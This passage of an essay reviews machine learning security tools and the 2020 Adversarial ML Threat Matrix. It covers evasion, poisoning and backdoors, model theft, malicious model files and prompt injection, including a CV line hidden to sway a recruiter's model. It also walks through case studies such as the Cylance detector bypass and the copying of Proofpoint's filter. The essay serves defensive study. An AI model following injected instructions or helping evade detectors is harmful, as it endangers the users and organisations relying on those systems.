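# Tools for finding weaknesses in machine learning systems, and the case studies expected to produce them

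## Machine learning weaknesses and the tools that look for them

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer derives a program's behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The result is a trained model, a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to turn an input (a photograph, an email, a question) into an output (a label, a score, an answer). A machine learning system is the model together with the data, code, files and services around it. Examples include spam filters, malware detectors, face recognition and chatbots, and somebody has a reason to attack each of them.

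Companies have a mature set of tools for finding weaknesses in ordinary software before criminals do. Such tools were scarce for machine learning systems in October 2020, when Microsoft, the American non-profit research organisation MITRE and eleven partners released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks with case studies. According to one report on the release, the case studies could guide security vendors in building such tools. How far that could work depends on what a weakness in a model is and what a tool can access.

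### Software bugs and model weaknesses

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) uses a broad definition of a vulnerability from a standard guide to disclosure: any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A programming error easily fits this definition. For example, a program might copy a user's text into memory without checking its length. The fault is in one place in the code, the same input triggers it every time, and the developer fixes it by adding the check and shipping an update.

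Musser and colleagues explain that a model's weaknesses arise from the interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, so they have no single location in the model. Developers can hardly predict them before training is over, and nobody can try every possible input afterwards. Access to the weights helps less than access to source code would, because a person cannot tell from millions of numbers what a model will do. Testers therefore run many attempts and report an attack success rate, the share that succeeded. If 30 attempts in 100 work, somebody still has to decide whether that is a defect. Even a single case can be hard to judge. Musser and colleagues give the example of sunglasses, which make a face harder to recognise whether or not the wearer means to attack anything.

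The other big difference is that machine learning models are harder to repair. Fixing a model may require retraining it at considerable expense, and the retrained model may do worse on ordinary inputs. Patches often fix a weakness only in part, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, gives examples from research on doctored images, in which one pair of researchers got past ten methods for detecting such images and another team broke thirteen proposed defences. It lists three kinds of defence that have held up better: training the model on attack examples with the correct labels, taking its most likely answer over many noisy versions of an input, and mathematical verification, which scales poorly to large models. All three involve a trade-off between robustness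 and accuracy, and all require extra computation. The widely used machine learning algorithms lack the proofs of security under stated conditions that modern cryptography often has.

The contrast is one of degree, though. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that conventional security has long had flaws with no general patch, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in processors, and the insecure protocol that routes traffic across the internet. The industry responds by blocking particular exploits, raising attackers' costs and adding layers of protection. Machine learning systems also contain plenty of ordinary bugs. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, cite a fault in open-source software behind ChatGPT that exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details. Finding and fixing that fault required no special theory of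 models.

### The main attacks

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. In one experiment, researchers made a model misclassify road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. An attacker with full knowledge of the model (white-box access) can calculate which small change is most effective. With black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Criminals often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 evasion attempts. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, none of which required optimisation. A tool that reproduces only the sophisticated attacks in the literature could miss the ones actually used against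 such a detector.

Poisoning means corrupting training data or feedback so that the model learns what the attacker wants. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down within a day because users had corrupted it through the conversations it learned from. Tampering can also create a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally unless an input contains a trigger. BadNets, the first published case, in 2017, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, after which the model put any image with the patch into the class the attackers had chosen. Crude poisoning is noticeable because it lowers a model's overall accuracy, but a test on clean images can miss a backdoor because those images never contain the trigger.

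Two kinds of attack try to extract secret information. Model theft, called model extraction in the research literature, means using a model's answers to many queries to reconstruct it or build a working imitation. One team did this to models behind several commercial online services. The attacker can then study the copy with white-box methods and try what they find on the original. Training data extraction means getting a model to reproduce material it learned from. Researchers recovered fragments of copyrighted *New York Times* articles by giving a language model a single sentence and letting it continue.

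Malicious model files are closer to conventional malware. Developers usually download trained models as files, and some file formats can carry program code as well as weights. A file in Python's pickle format, for example, can run an attacker's command when someone loads it, even if the model itself is sound. In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) examined 854 machine learning software repositories and listed pickle among the most severe sources of vulnerabilities in them.

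Prompt injection is an attack on large language models, the models behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. The attacker places text where the model will read it, written so that the model follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. In SQL injection, a much older attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart. A language model processes instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens, so David C thinks a complete fix for prompt injection may never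 come.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which is getting a model to break its own safety rules. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes the two because injected text may serve other purposes, such as stealing data or misusing a tool the model can access. The danger is greater with agents, which are language models that can use tools and take actions. A sentence that makes a chatbot give an offensive reply may make an agent with database access delete records.

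### What a tool can see, and when

Natanzi and Tang divide the life of a language model system into eight stages. Five are enough for comparing tools, and each has different material to examine.

| Stage | Material to examine | What a tool can find there | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Training examples, labels, origins | Outliers, private data, unknown sources | Poisoned examples that resemble good ones |
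| Model file | The saved file and any code in it | Commands that run on loading, signs of tampering | A backdoor in the weights |
| Trained model | Answers to test inputs, sometimes the weights | Evasion, memorised data, some backdoors | Failures that no test input triggers |
| Deployed application | Live inputs and outputs, permissions, tool calls | Prompt injection through documents, excessive privileges | The origin of a fault in the training data |
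| Incident | Logs, stored data, old model versions | The attacker's route and the damage | Anything that nobody recorded |

One early method for cleaning training data retrains the model with and without a given example and discards the example if including it lowers accuracy. This catches clumsy poisoning but is much weaker against an attacker who leaves the labels correct and makes only small changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that two well-known cleaning techniques failed against backdoors of this kind in malware detectors. Other tools check the trained model. Some try to reconstruct the trigger of a suspected backdoor, but they generally assume a fixed pattern, and newer triggers vary with the input. Another approach trains a second model to recognise backdoored ones, which requires thousands of specially trained models as examples.

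Tests of the model alone also leave out much of what matters in use. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) distinguishes between testing the model and testing the whole system, from conception to retirement. Whether a successful prompt injection can send an email depends on the permissions a developer gave the application, which can't be found by examining the model's weights. According to *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026), developers make many of the most important security decisions while preparing data and training the model, but much of the formal evidence and documentation appears only around distribution and deployment. A buyer who tests a finished product may find a problem without being able to investigate its cause.

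After an incident, defenders need to detect the attack, judge its urgency, respond and establish what happened. In poisoning cases, investigators can sometimes trace a wrong output to the training examples responsible, provided the developer kept them. For language models, David C recommends considering logs of full inputs and outputs along with tool calls, partly because attackers usually need several tries and their failed calls may give early warning.

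### Five kinds of tool and practice

An attack library is a software package of attack algorithms that researchers run against a model. The user has to choose an attack, connect it to the model and interpret the result. A scanner automates more of this work by running a fixed or generated set of tests on a model or model file and reporting suspected weaknesses. When the test is an attack, a component called the evaluator decides whether it succeeded. Checking whether a label changed is easy, but judging whether a paragraph of text contains usable harmful advice is much harder. An evaluator that gets this wrong will produce a wrong attack success rate, however good the attacks are.

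Red teaming is a practice in which people attack their own system, or a client's, to find weaknesses before others do, sometimes using libraries and scanners. The term covers different activities. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teaming and 69 about conventional red teaming. The AI papers did not report scanning or vulnerability analysis as stages of the work, and none of the conventional papers described an attack on an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what working teams do, but this difference suggests that tools used in one kind of red teaming would not automatically reach people doing the other.

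A runtime filter is software that checks a deployed model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classes as harmful. It can stop an attack even if nobody has found the underlying weakness, but it does not fix that weakness. David C warns against filters that only block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. An audit examines a system against stated criteria and produces a result that others are meant to rely on. A scan may supply evidence for an audit, but a clean scan shows only that a particular set of tests found nothing.

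No single kind of tool covers a whole system. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) compares several open-source tools and finds that conventional scanners examine networks and source code but do not test a model's behaviour, while red-teaming software for language models tests behaviour but does not identify the underlying servers and services. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival tool that they say covers both, so it probably stresses the gaps, but the difference it describes is plausible.

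### How conventional security turns attacks into tools

The way ordinary software flaws are handled helps explain why case studies were expected to lead to tools. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it, and the vendor prepares a fix. The flaw receives a unique identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which aims to assign one to every publicly disclosed vulnerability. The flaw often receives a severity score too. The maker of a scanner then writes a test, perhaps a check for the affected version number or a harmless probe that gets a telltale response. Thousands of organisations can now routinely check for the flaw by running the scanner, without understanding how anyone discovered it.

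CVE identifiers name individual flaws, while MITRE ATT&CK catalogues attackers' methods. MITRE started the catalogue in 2013 and builds it mainly from public threat intelligence and incident reports. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain its vocabulary using password theft as an example. A tactic is the attacker's reason for acting, such as obtaining credentials. A technique is the means, such as copying stored credentials out of a computer's operating system. A procedure is a specific implementation of a technique, including the program used and the process attacked. These common names let defenders compare which techniques competing products detect. MITRE created the list for a similar purpose, as a basis for testing sensors and analysis methods in a research project on detecting intruders inside a network.

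Strom, Applebaum and colleagues wrote *MITRE ATT&CK*, their account of the catalogue's design, partly as a guide for people building similar catalogues for other technologies. MITRE ATLAS, the successor to the 2020 matrix, is one such catalogue. MITRE (2023) describes it as modelled on ATT&CK and drawn from both real attacks and realistic demonstrations by security researchers. Toolmakers use ATLAS's names for techniques. For example, *BlackIce* (2025), which presents a bundle of open-source testing tools, matches what the bundle can do to ATLAS techniques such as evasion and data leakage. The matching shows users which techniques have at least one test, but not how good the tests are or whether case studies inspired them.

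The conventional route may not carry over to models, because it relies on a flaw staying the same across copies of a product and disappearing when the vendor fixes it. Models that developers constantly retrain, or adapt separately for each customer, may not share a weakness even when they share a name. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an unpatchable weakness as a class and each implementation of the attack as a separate vulnerability, which would at least give scanner makers something definite to test. Classification standards and disclosure policies are also less settled for AI. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) finds no widely accepted standard for classifying AI weaknesses, and 82 per cent of the AI vendors studied in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) had no disclosure policy specific to AI.

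However, evasion attacks built against one model often work on another, apparently because different models learn similar boundaries between classes, and some text strings that bypass one language model's safeguards also bypass those of others. A published attack can therefore be useful beyond its first target. The conventional route will probably work best for malicious model files, where a scanner can look for dangerous code much as it would in any other file, and worst for prompt injection, where the attacker can rephrase the attack at will and the vendor has no complete fix.

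## 2016 to 2020: attacks on products, a survey of missing tools and a shared catalogue

Before October 2020 there were few published attacks on machine learning products in real use. Members of the public corrupted the chatbot Tay. Outside researchers got past a malware detector and a mail filter to show it was possible, and Microsoft's staff disrupted one of the company's cloud services as an exercise.

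### Four attacks on deployed products

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Tay used Twitter conversations as training data. MITRE's *Case Studies Page* (2020), published with the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, describes how ordinary users coordinated to exploit this until Tay's posts became offensive.

It is uncertain how much of this was poisoning. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the account began by parroting users and only later produced offensive posts of its own. A chatbot can repeat a sentence without learning from it, and MITRE gives no detail on how or when the model learned from new conversations. The harm was offence and embarrassment rather than theft or a break-in. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Microsoft's head of research,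 Peter Lee, apologised two days after the launch.

The malware detector was Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that uses a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, published a way around it on 18 July 2019. They read public material about the product, switched on its detailed logging and worked out which features of a file raised or lowered its score. They also found a second model that could override the first. SC Media traced the weakness to Cylance's programmers, who had put files from a popular video game on a list of approved programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms. The researchers added strings of text from the game's main program to the end of malicious files. The product then rated the files harmless, although the malware still worked as before.

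Estimates of the success rate vary. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes Skylight's figures, which say the bypass worked for all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and close to 90 per cent of a larger set of 384. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about software flaws, gives a reported rate of about 85 per cent and a rate of 50 per cent in Cylance's internal tests in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). CERT thought an attacker would need little effort at either rate. Its warning mentions no criminal use of the method.

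Skylight had not told Cylance before publishing, which Loeb (2019) criticised in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* as a departure from normal practice. Cylance sent customers a patch within three days. The patch added controls against tampering, adjusted the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to abuse. Cylance considered the flaw fully fixed, but CERT expected the patch to stop the published strings while leaving attackers plenty of other features to manipulate. CERT advised makers of security products to keep conventional detection methods alongside machine learning, and to test their models with an existing attack library (CleverHans, Foolbox or the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox).

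The attack on Proofpoint's mail filter was possible because the filter wrote its scores into the headers of emails. Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected these scores and used them to train a copy of the filter's model. They experimented on the copy offline, where Proofpoint could not see them, and used what they learned to write malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably. They presented the attack at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019.

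NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) records the flaw under an identifier published on 30 March 2020. This is probably the first CVE for a machine learning component in a commercial product. Microsoft's announcement of the matrix dates the first one to 2020 as well, but does not name the product. The NIST record classifies the weakness as "Incorrect Comparison", a general software category that does not describe copying a model.

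Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) describes the problem as minor, with a severity of 3.7 out of 10. The affected engine scored only spam, not viruses or other malware, and most customers also used a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time for each recipient. The researchers' method also depended on mail systems that bounced messages sent to invalid addresses with the scores still in the headers. Customers could prevent this by changing a setting or removing the score header. Proofpoint had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but these details are specific. They matter for toolmakers because the recommended remedies were ordinary configuration changes that left the model as it was. Neither Proofpoint nor NIST mentions any criminal use.

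In the cloud service case, Microsoft's own red team attacked an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform, that used machine learning to decide which physical computer should run each requested program. Hyrum Anderson, who worked on machine learning security there, described the exercise at a conference, and Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* reports the steps. The team started with valid login details, assuming that a real attacker could get them through phishing or reused passwords. They found that anyone could read the training data and key parts of the data collection process, so they built a rough copy of the model and used it to search for requests that would make the service put too much work on one computer. They then logged in through a different account and made those requests with programs that used a lot of processor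 time and memory, leaving too little for other programs on the same computer.

In MITRE's account, the team found the model file itself, whereas Anderson described a "poor man's" copy that was probably not identical to the original. Neither account mentions harm to customers. Much of the attack was conventional, relying on login details and on files that too many people could read.

### Microsoft's survey of 28 organisations

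Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing infrastructure, though sometimes one person did both jobs. Eighteen organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Most of the 28 built models with standard software frameworks, ten relied on machine learning services from cloud providers, and two built everything from scratch.

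The authors acknowledge that the sample was not representative. It left out start-ups, consisted mostly of organisations in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, and came largely from the United States and Europe. The authors also chose organisations with relatively mature machine learning work. One would expect such organisations to have the strongest defences, so a wider sample might well have shown weaker ones.

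The paper gives two versions of the survey's best-known figure, the number of organisations that lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The introduction gives 25 of 28, while the detailed findings give 22 of 25, leaving out three government organisations that did not answer the question satisfactorily. The introduction's figure may include those three as lacking tools. A table in the paper also has 22 against 3, but for a slightly different question, whether organisations secure their machine learning systems today. The discrepancy makes little difference, since the share is 89 per cent by the first count and 88 per cent by the second. It would still be 79 per cent if all three government organisations had been well equipped.

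The figure also changed meaning as people repeated it. Microsoft's announcement kept the wording about tools, but in a draft of the matrix MITRE and its partners wrote that 25 organisations did not know how to secure their systems. People who lack knowledge need training or guidance at least as much as a product. Kumar and colleagues also found that knowledge was often lacking. Only 5 of the 28 organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and many security analysts assumed that popular frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against them.

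The interviewers also asked which single attack would affect each organisation most.

| Attack | Answers |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model theft | 6 |
| Model inversion (recovering private features of the training data) | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) | 3 |
| Evasion with altered inputs | 2 |
| Evasion in the physical world | 0 |
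| Reprogramming a model for another purpose | 0 |
| Training data recovered by a malicious provider | 0 |
| Attack on the machine learning supply chain | 0 |
| Exploiting ordinary software that the system depends on | 0 |

The answers and the paper's table of organisation types both add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so the authors may have counted one organisation twice. Nobody chose supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with a model or another component before the victim downloads it. Each organisation could pick only one attack, so some may still have worried about these, but the result suggests that customers were not yet asking for scanners of model files.

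Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning may have ranked first because of Tay. A medium-sized financial technology company told them it feared inappropriate recommendations "like attack on Tay". This is some evidence that a famous case can influence what companies worry about, even if their products have little in common with a chatbot.

### The twelve gaps

Kumar and colleagues assessed machine learning against the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for finding flaws in software before customers receive it. Microsoft developed these practices after the Code Red worm exploited a one-line error in its web server software in 2001. In January 2002 the company stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs. Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45 per cent between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91 per cent between two versions of Microsoft's database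 software. These comparisons can't show that the new practices caused the whole decline, but Code Red is a good precedent for an attack that led to better methods. Unlike most of the machine learning cases, it was a real attack on working servers.

The authors listed twelve things that machine learning lacked by comparison. The first five concern development, the next three concern preparation for deployment, and the last four concern a system under attack.

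| Gap | What ordinary software had | What machine learning still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Curated repository of attacks | MITRE ATT&CK | A searchable collection where researchers register new attacks |
| 2. Secure coding practices | Published rules for languages such as Python and C | Examples of code that does and doesn't meet security guidance |
| 3. Static and dynamic analysis | Tools that examine code before and while it runs | Wider tests of running models, and tools that check code before it runs |
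| 4. Auditing and logging | Records of events such as a program starting | Records in which an attack on a model leaves a trace |
| 5. Detection and monitoring | Detection rules in a common format | Rules that analysts can share and use in their existing monitoring systems |
| 6. Automated tools in the deployment pipeline | Security checks at each stage of a software build | Attack tests that run automatically in the same way |
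| 7. Red teaming | Standard practice for critical applications | Independent teams that attack machine learning systems |
| 8. Transparency centres | Secure sites where outsiders can inspect source code | Similar inspection of platforms, services and models on devices |
| 9. Tracking and scoring vulnerabilities | CVE identifiers and severity scores | Identifiers, an agreed scoring method and scans for known weaknesses |
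| 10. Incident response | Ways to find and isolate affected machines | Ways to judge how far an attack has spread and contain it |
| 11. Forensics | Methods for finding the cause and sometimes the attacker | Agreement on which models, data and records to collect, and how |
| 12. Remediation | Regular patches | Guidance on patching a model and checking that the patch works |

Case studies could fill much of the first gap and supply material for the tests in the third and sixth. They would help less with the others. For example, a company cannot create a transparency centre or keep better logs just by reading about Tay. Kumar and colleagues were therefore proposing much more than a set of attack tests, and part of their programme depended on customers, regulators and vendors changing how they worked.

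### What later surveys found

No later survey repeated Microsoft's questions to the same organisations, so there is no direct measure of how far the shortage of tools has eased. The closest follow-up is about how often attacks happen. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 17.3 per cent said they had encountered a circumvention of their AI systems. When asked for details, only five people (3.6 per cent) described attacks on machine learning itself. Three of these were evasion, but two of the three involved autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them intentionally. In the clearest case of poisoning, a partner company's employees, who felt threatened by automation, stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. Other respondents described data breaches, or intruders who used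 their computers to mine cryptocurrency.

Grosse and colleagues also found that practitioners reported more protective measures in their organisations if they had encountered a circumvention, if they expected an attack, or if the organisation had used machine learning for longer. Company size made no significant difference. These findings only weakly support the idea that attacks lead to defences, because the measures included documentation and incident response plans as well as technical protection, and an organisation with better monitoring may simply notice more attacks.

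Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference, for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. Five had found security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects they had worked on. Concern about attacks was associated with education or work experience in security, but not with a background in machine learning. The sample was small and the study made several statistical comparisons, so this is weak evidence at most, but it is consistent with Microsoft's decision to address security staff.

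There is better evidence that red teaming has become a job. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues knew of one company, Facebook, that had started an AI red team, and considered the practice unexplored elsewhere. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 17 people involved in or close to red teaming of generative AI in China, including in-house testers, outside contractors and staff of independent red-teaming companies. The researchers sought these people out, so we can't tell from the interviews how common such work is. The study also focused on harm to users from AI-generated content, a wider concern than the deliberate attacks in Microsoft's survey.

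In the largest recent survey, the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64 per cent of organisations said they had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. More than a third still did not report having one. The survey had 804 respondents in 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. A process may be no more than a questionnaire that a supplier fills in, so the 64 per cent does not show a reversal of Microsoft's 25 in 28.

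### The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix

The matrix was an attempt to fill the first of the twelve gaps. Five of the survey's eight authors are listed as contributors to the draft, so the people who identified the need for a repository also helped to build it. This explains why the matrix matches the survey so closely, but it means Microsoft's survey was not an independent test of demand for the matrix.

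The eleven partners of Microsoft and MITRE were Bosch, IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus, Deep Instinct, Two Six Labs, PricewaterhouseCoopers, the University of Toronto, Cardiff University, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (home of CERT) and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. Will Pearce, one of the two researchers who had copied Proofpoint's model, contributed as a member of Microsoft's team.

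MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* follows the layout of ATT&CK, with tactics such as reconnaissance and evasion as columns and techniques in the cells below them. Under reconnaissance, it describes attackers who search technical publications, blog posts and press releases to learn how an organisation uses machine learning. Techniques specific to machine learning appear in orange, and those taken from ATT&CK appear in white. The matrix includes both kinds because, in the real cases the contributors saw, attackers used conventional methods, machine learning methods or a combination. Each tactic refers to the machine learning part of a network, so "persistence" means keeping a foothold there rather than in the company's other computers.

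The contributors acknowledged that the matrix listed only known techniques, prescribed no definitive defences and offered no way to rank risks. A security team could use it to check whether it had considered model theft, but not to decide whether to spend more on preventing it than on preventing phishing.

Seven case studies came with the first public version on 23 October 2020.

| Case | Attacker | Method | Reported consequence |
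|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI, a face recognition company | Outside researcher | Registered an account on a badly configured code repository | Access to login details, private code and 70,000 video samples |
| GPT-2, an OpenAI language model | Machine learning researchers | Rebuilt the model from public documentation | Release of a copy before OpenAI released the full model |
| Proofpoint | Outside researchers | Copied the model, then evaded the filter | None beyond the demonstration |
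| Tay | Twitter users | Poisoned the training data | Offensive posts and withdrawal of the product |
| Azure service | Microsoft's red team | Tested an attack offline, then used it on the service | Disruption during the exercise |
| Microsoft product for running AI on local devices | Microsoft's red team | Altered an image until the model misjudged it | None beyond the exercise |
| Commercial face identification service | MITRE's red team | Used a specially designed physical patch | None beyond the demonstration |

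Of the seven cases, only Tay involved clearly hostile attackers. The Clearview researcher used no machine learning technique, and the GPT-2 researchers did not break into any system. Four of the cases involve evasion, which only two respondents in Microsoft's survey had picked as the most serious attack. The collection was therefore a better guide to what researchers could do than to what criminals were doing or customers feared.

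MITRE added four more cases within six weeks. The first, on 10 November, was an attack in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an imitation of commercial translation services and used it to find sentences that the real ones mistranslated. On 3 December MITRE added the Cylance attack and two cases that look more like crime. In one, someone uploaded many altered versions of a ransomware program to a platform for sharing malware samples. Several security vendors began to classify the files as that ransomware, though most of them would not run. In the other, attackers turned photographs of victims into videos with blinking eyes and fed them to a face recognition system through a phone's camera software. McAfee, a security vendor, and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, reported these two cases from their own work. Companies that met such attacks could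 evidently learn from them without a public catalogue.

MITRE asked contributors for attacks on commercial systems in production, which kept out purely academic experiments. It also asked them to follow responsible disclosure, but still included the Cylance attack, whose discoverers had published without warning the vendor.

### What the partners expected

Microsoft aimed the matrix at security analysts, who watch an organisation's systems for signs of attack. It chose the ATT&CK layout so that analysts would not have to learn a new one. It hoped they would use the case studies to plan protection and detection, carry out similar exercises in their own organisations and check whether their monitoring worked. Microsoft did not predict a market for new security products in its announcement.

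MITRE had similar hopes. Mikel Rodriguez, who led its AI centre, thought red teams needed real incidents to work from because the range of imaginable attacks was endless. He also wanted a common language so that organisations could exchange information. Charles Clancy, head of MITRE Labs, said organisations would share incidents only with a neutral party they trusted, a role MITRE could fill. Clancy also thought people often overstated the risks of AI, which was typically not the first thing an adversary would attack.

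In Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*, Jonathan Spring of the Software Engineering Institute, who had co-written CERT's warning about Cylance, said that users of machine learning should make sure the wider system could tolerate a fault in the model. He said they could also look for attacks on the model without knowing much about how it worked.

The prediction about toolmakers comes from a journalist's article in TechTalks, *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real*, which says the matrix and case studies can help analysts find weak spots and "can guide security tool vendors in creating new tools". This is the journalist's own statement, not a quotation from any of the partners. Pin-Yu Chen, a contributor from IBM whom TechTalks interviewed, came closest to the same idea by proposing that developers routinely test models, much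 as car makers crash-test cars. Chen was calling for a change in how developers work, which might or might not require them to buy new tools.

### From a case study to a product

TechTalks did not explain how a case study would lead to a tool. The argument seems to have four plausible but uncertain steps: a case proves that the threat is real, a common format makes the case reusable, a vendor turns it into a test, and buyers pay for that test.

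The cases prove that attacks on commercial systems are possible. But demonstrations by researchers are weak evidence of how often criminals will do the same, and the survey by Grosse and colleagues includes few real attacks. Malware authors and spammers already have strong reasons to evade filters, however, so an easy way to do so is serious even before anyone uses it. Criminal use is more doubtful for the physical patch attack on a face identification service, because an impostor might find a simpler way in.

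A common format helps people compare attacks. The researchers in the Proofpoint, face identification and translation cases developed their attacks on a substitute model before trying the real one, and Microsoft concluded from its own experience that stealing a model is often a step towards evasion. But a toolmaker who wants to reproduce an attack needs inputs, code and details of the target, and a technique's name provides none of these. The Proofpoint entry links to the researchers' slides and code, but the three red-team entries list no source. The short summary doesn't give readers enough detail to settle the disagreement over whether Microsoft's team had found the Azure model file.

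Turning a case into a test is difficult because a narrow test soon becomes obsolete and a broad one may not need the case. A scanner that tried the published Cylance strings would have been useful for three days, until the patch arrived. A general test of malware detectors could use the attack libraries that CERT recommended in August 2019, more than a year before the matrix. CSET's *Hacking AI* also describes attack code as already widespread and defences as lagging behind. Case studies could still help vendors choose which tests to write first. After the Proofpoint attack, for example, a vendor might start by checking whether a product reveals its scores to outsiders, which is fairly easy to automate.

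Weak demand from buyers was probably the main obstacle in 2020. All 28 organisations in Microsoft's survey considered the security of AI important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst called attacks on machine learning "futuristic" compared with phishing and ordinary malware, and some organisations expected their cloud providers to handle the problem. A frightening case might change their minds, as Tay had apparently done for the financial technology company, but a worried company may still not set aside money for security. Companies may also buy security tools because a law or a customer requires it, or because they have begun to use AI much more widely. The World Economic Forum's figure rose by 27 percentage points in one year, more than five years after the matrix appeared and during a period of rapid adoption, so the case studies of 2020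 are unlikely to be the main reason for the rise.

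## 2016 to 2021: attack libraries and the first tool for security teams

The attack libraries that CERT recommended after the Cylance bypass were all older than the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. They came from academic research on evasion, which grew quickly after 2013, when researchers showed that small, calculated changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. A group at the University of Cagliari in Italy included its own evasion attack in an early library. *AdversariaLib* (2016) presents this library as the first open-source one for testing models against carefully targeted attacks. The larger libraries that followed were mainly for researchers and developers. In 2021, Microsoft released a tool for security teams that was built on these larger libraries.

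### What the libraries contain

If a researcher reports that a model still gets 90 per cent of its answers right under attack, readers can't tell whether the model is robust or the attack code is weak. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) therefore offered standard versions of the main attacks in CleverHans and, in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, asked researchers to report which version and settings they had used. They also wanted developers to train models on attack examples alongside ordinary ones.

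| Library | Made by | Models covered | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | Google Brain, Pennsylvania State University and others | Neural networks | Evasion attacks, training on attack examples |
| Foolbox | University of Tübingen | Neural networks in six software frameworks | More than 15 evasion attacks |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | IBM | Neural networks; from version 1.0 also decision trees and several other kinds | Evasion attacks, defences, detectors for evasion and poisoning |
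| SecML | University of Cagliari | Neural networks and older kinds of classifier | Evasion and poisoning attacks, explanations of a model's decisions |

In *Foolbox*, Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) measure robustness by the smallest change to an input that makes a model fail, averaged over many inputs. The true minimum is nearly impossible to find in practice, and a failed attack may make a weak model look strong. They recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest successful change. Even then, the result is only an upper limit on the minimum, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller change.

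ART covered the widest range of models. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes it as intended for both researchers running large experiments and developers building secure applications. SecML could plot how quickly a model's performance falls as an attack gets stronger. In a demonstration in *secml* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2019), an attack that could alter only the licence plate in a photograph of a racing car made a neural network classify the car as a tiger.

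Poisoning, the attack that most worried the companies in Microsoft's survey, got less attention. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, found that only a few libraries covered it. ART had the most attacks and defences, while SecML's poisoning attacks worked on three fairly simple kinds of model.

All four libraries were free, but they were packages for people who could program in Python.

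### The gradient attack

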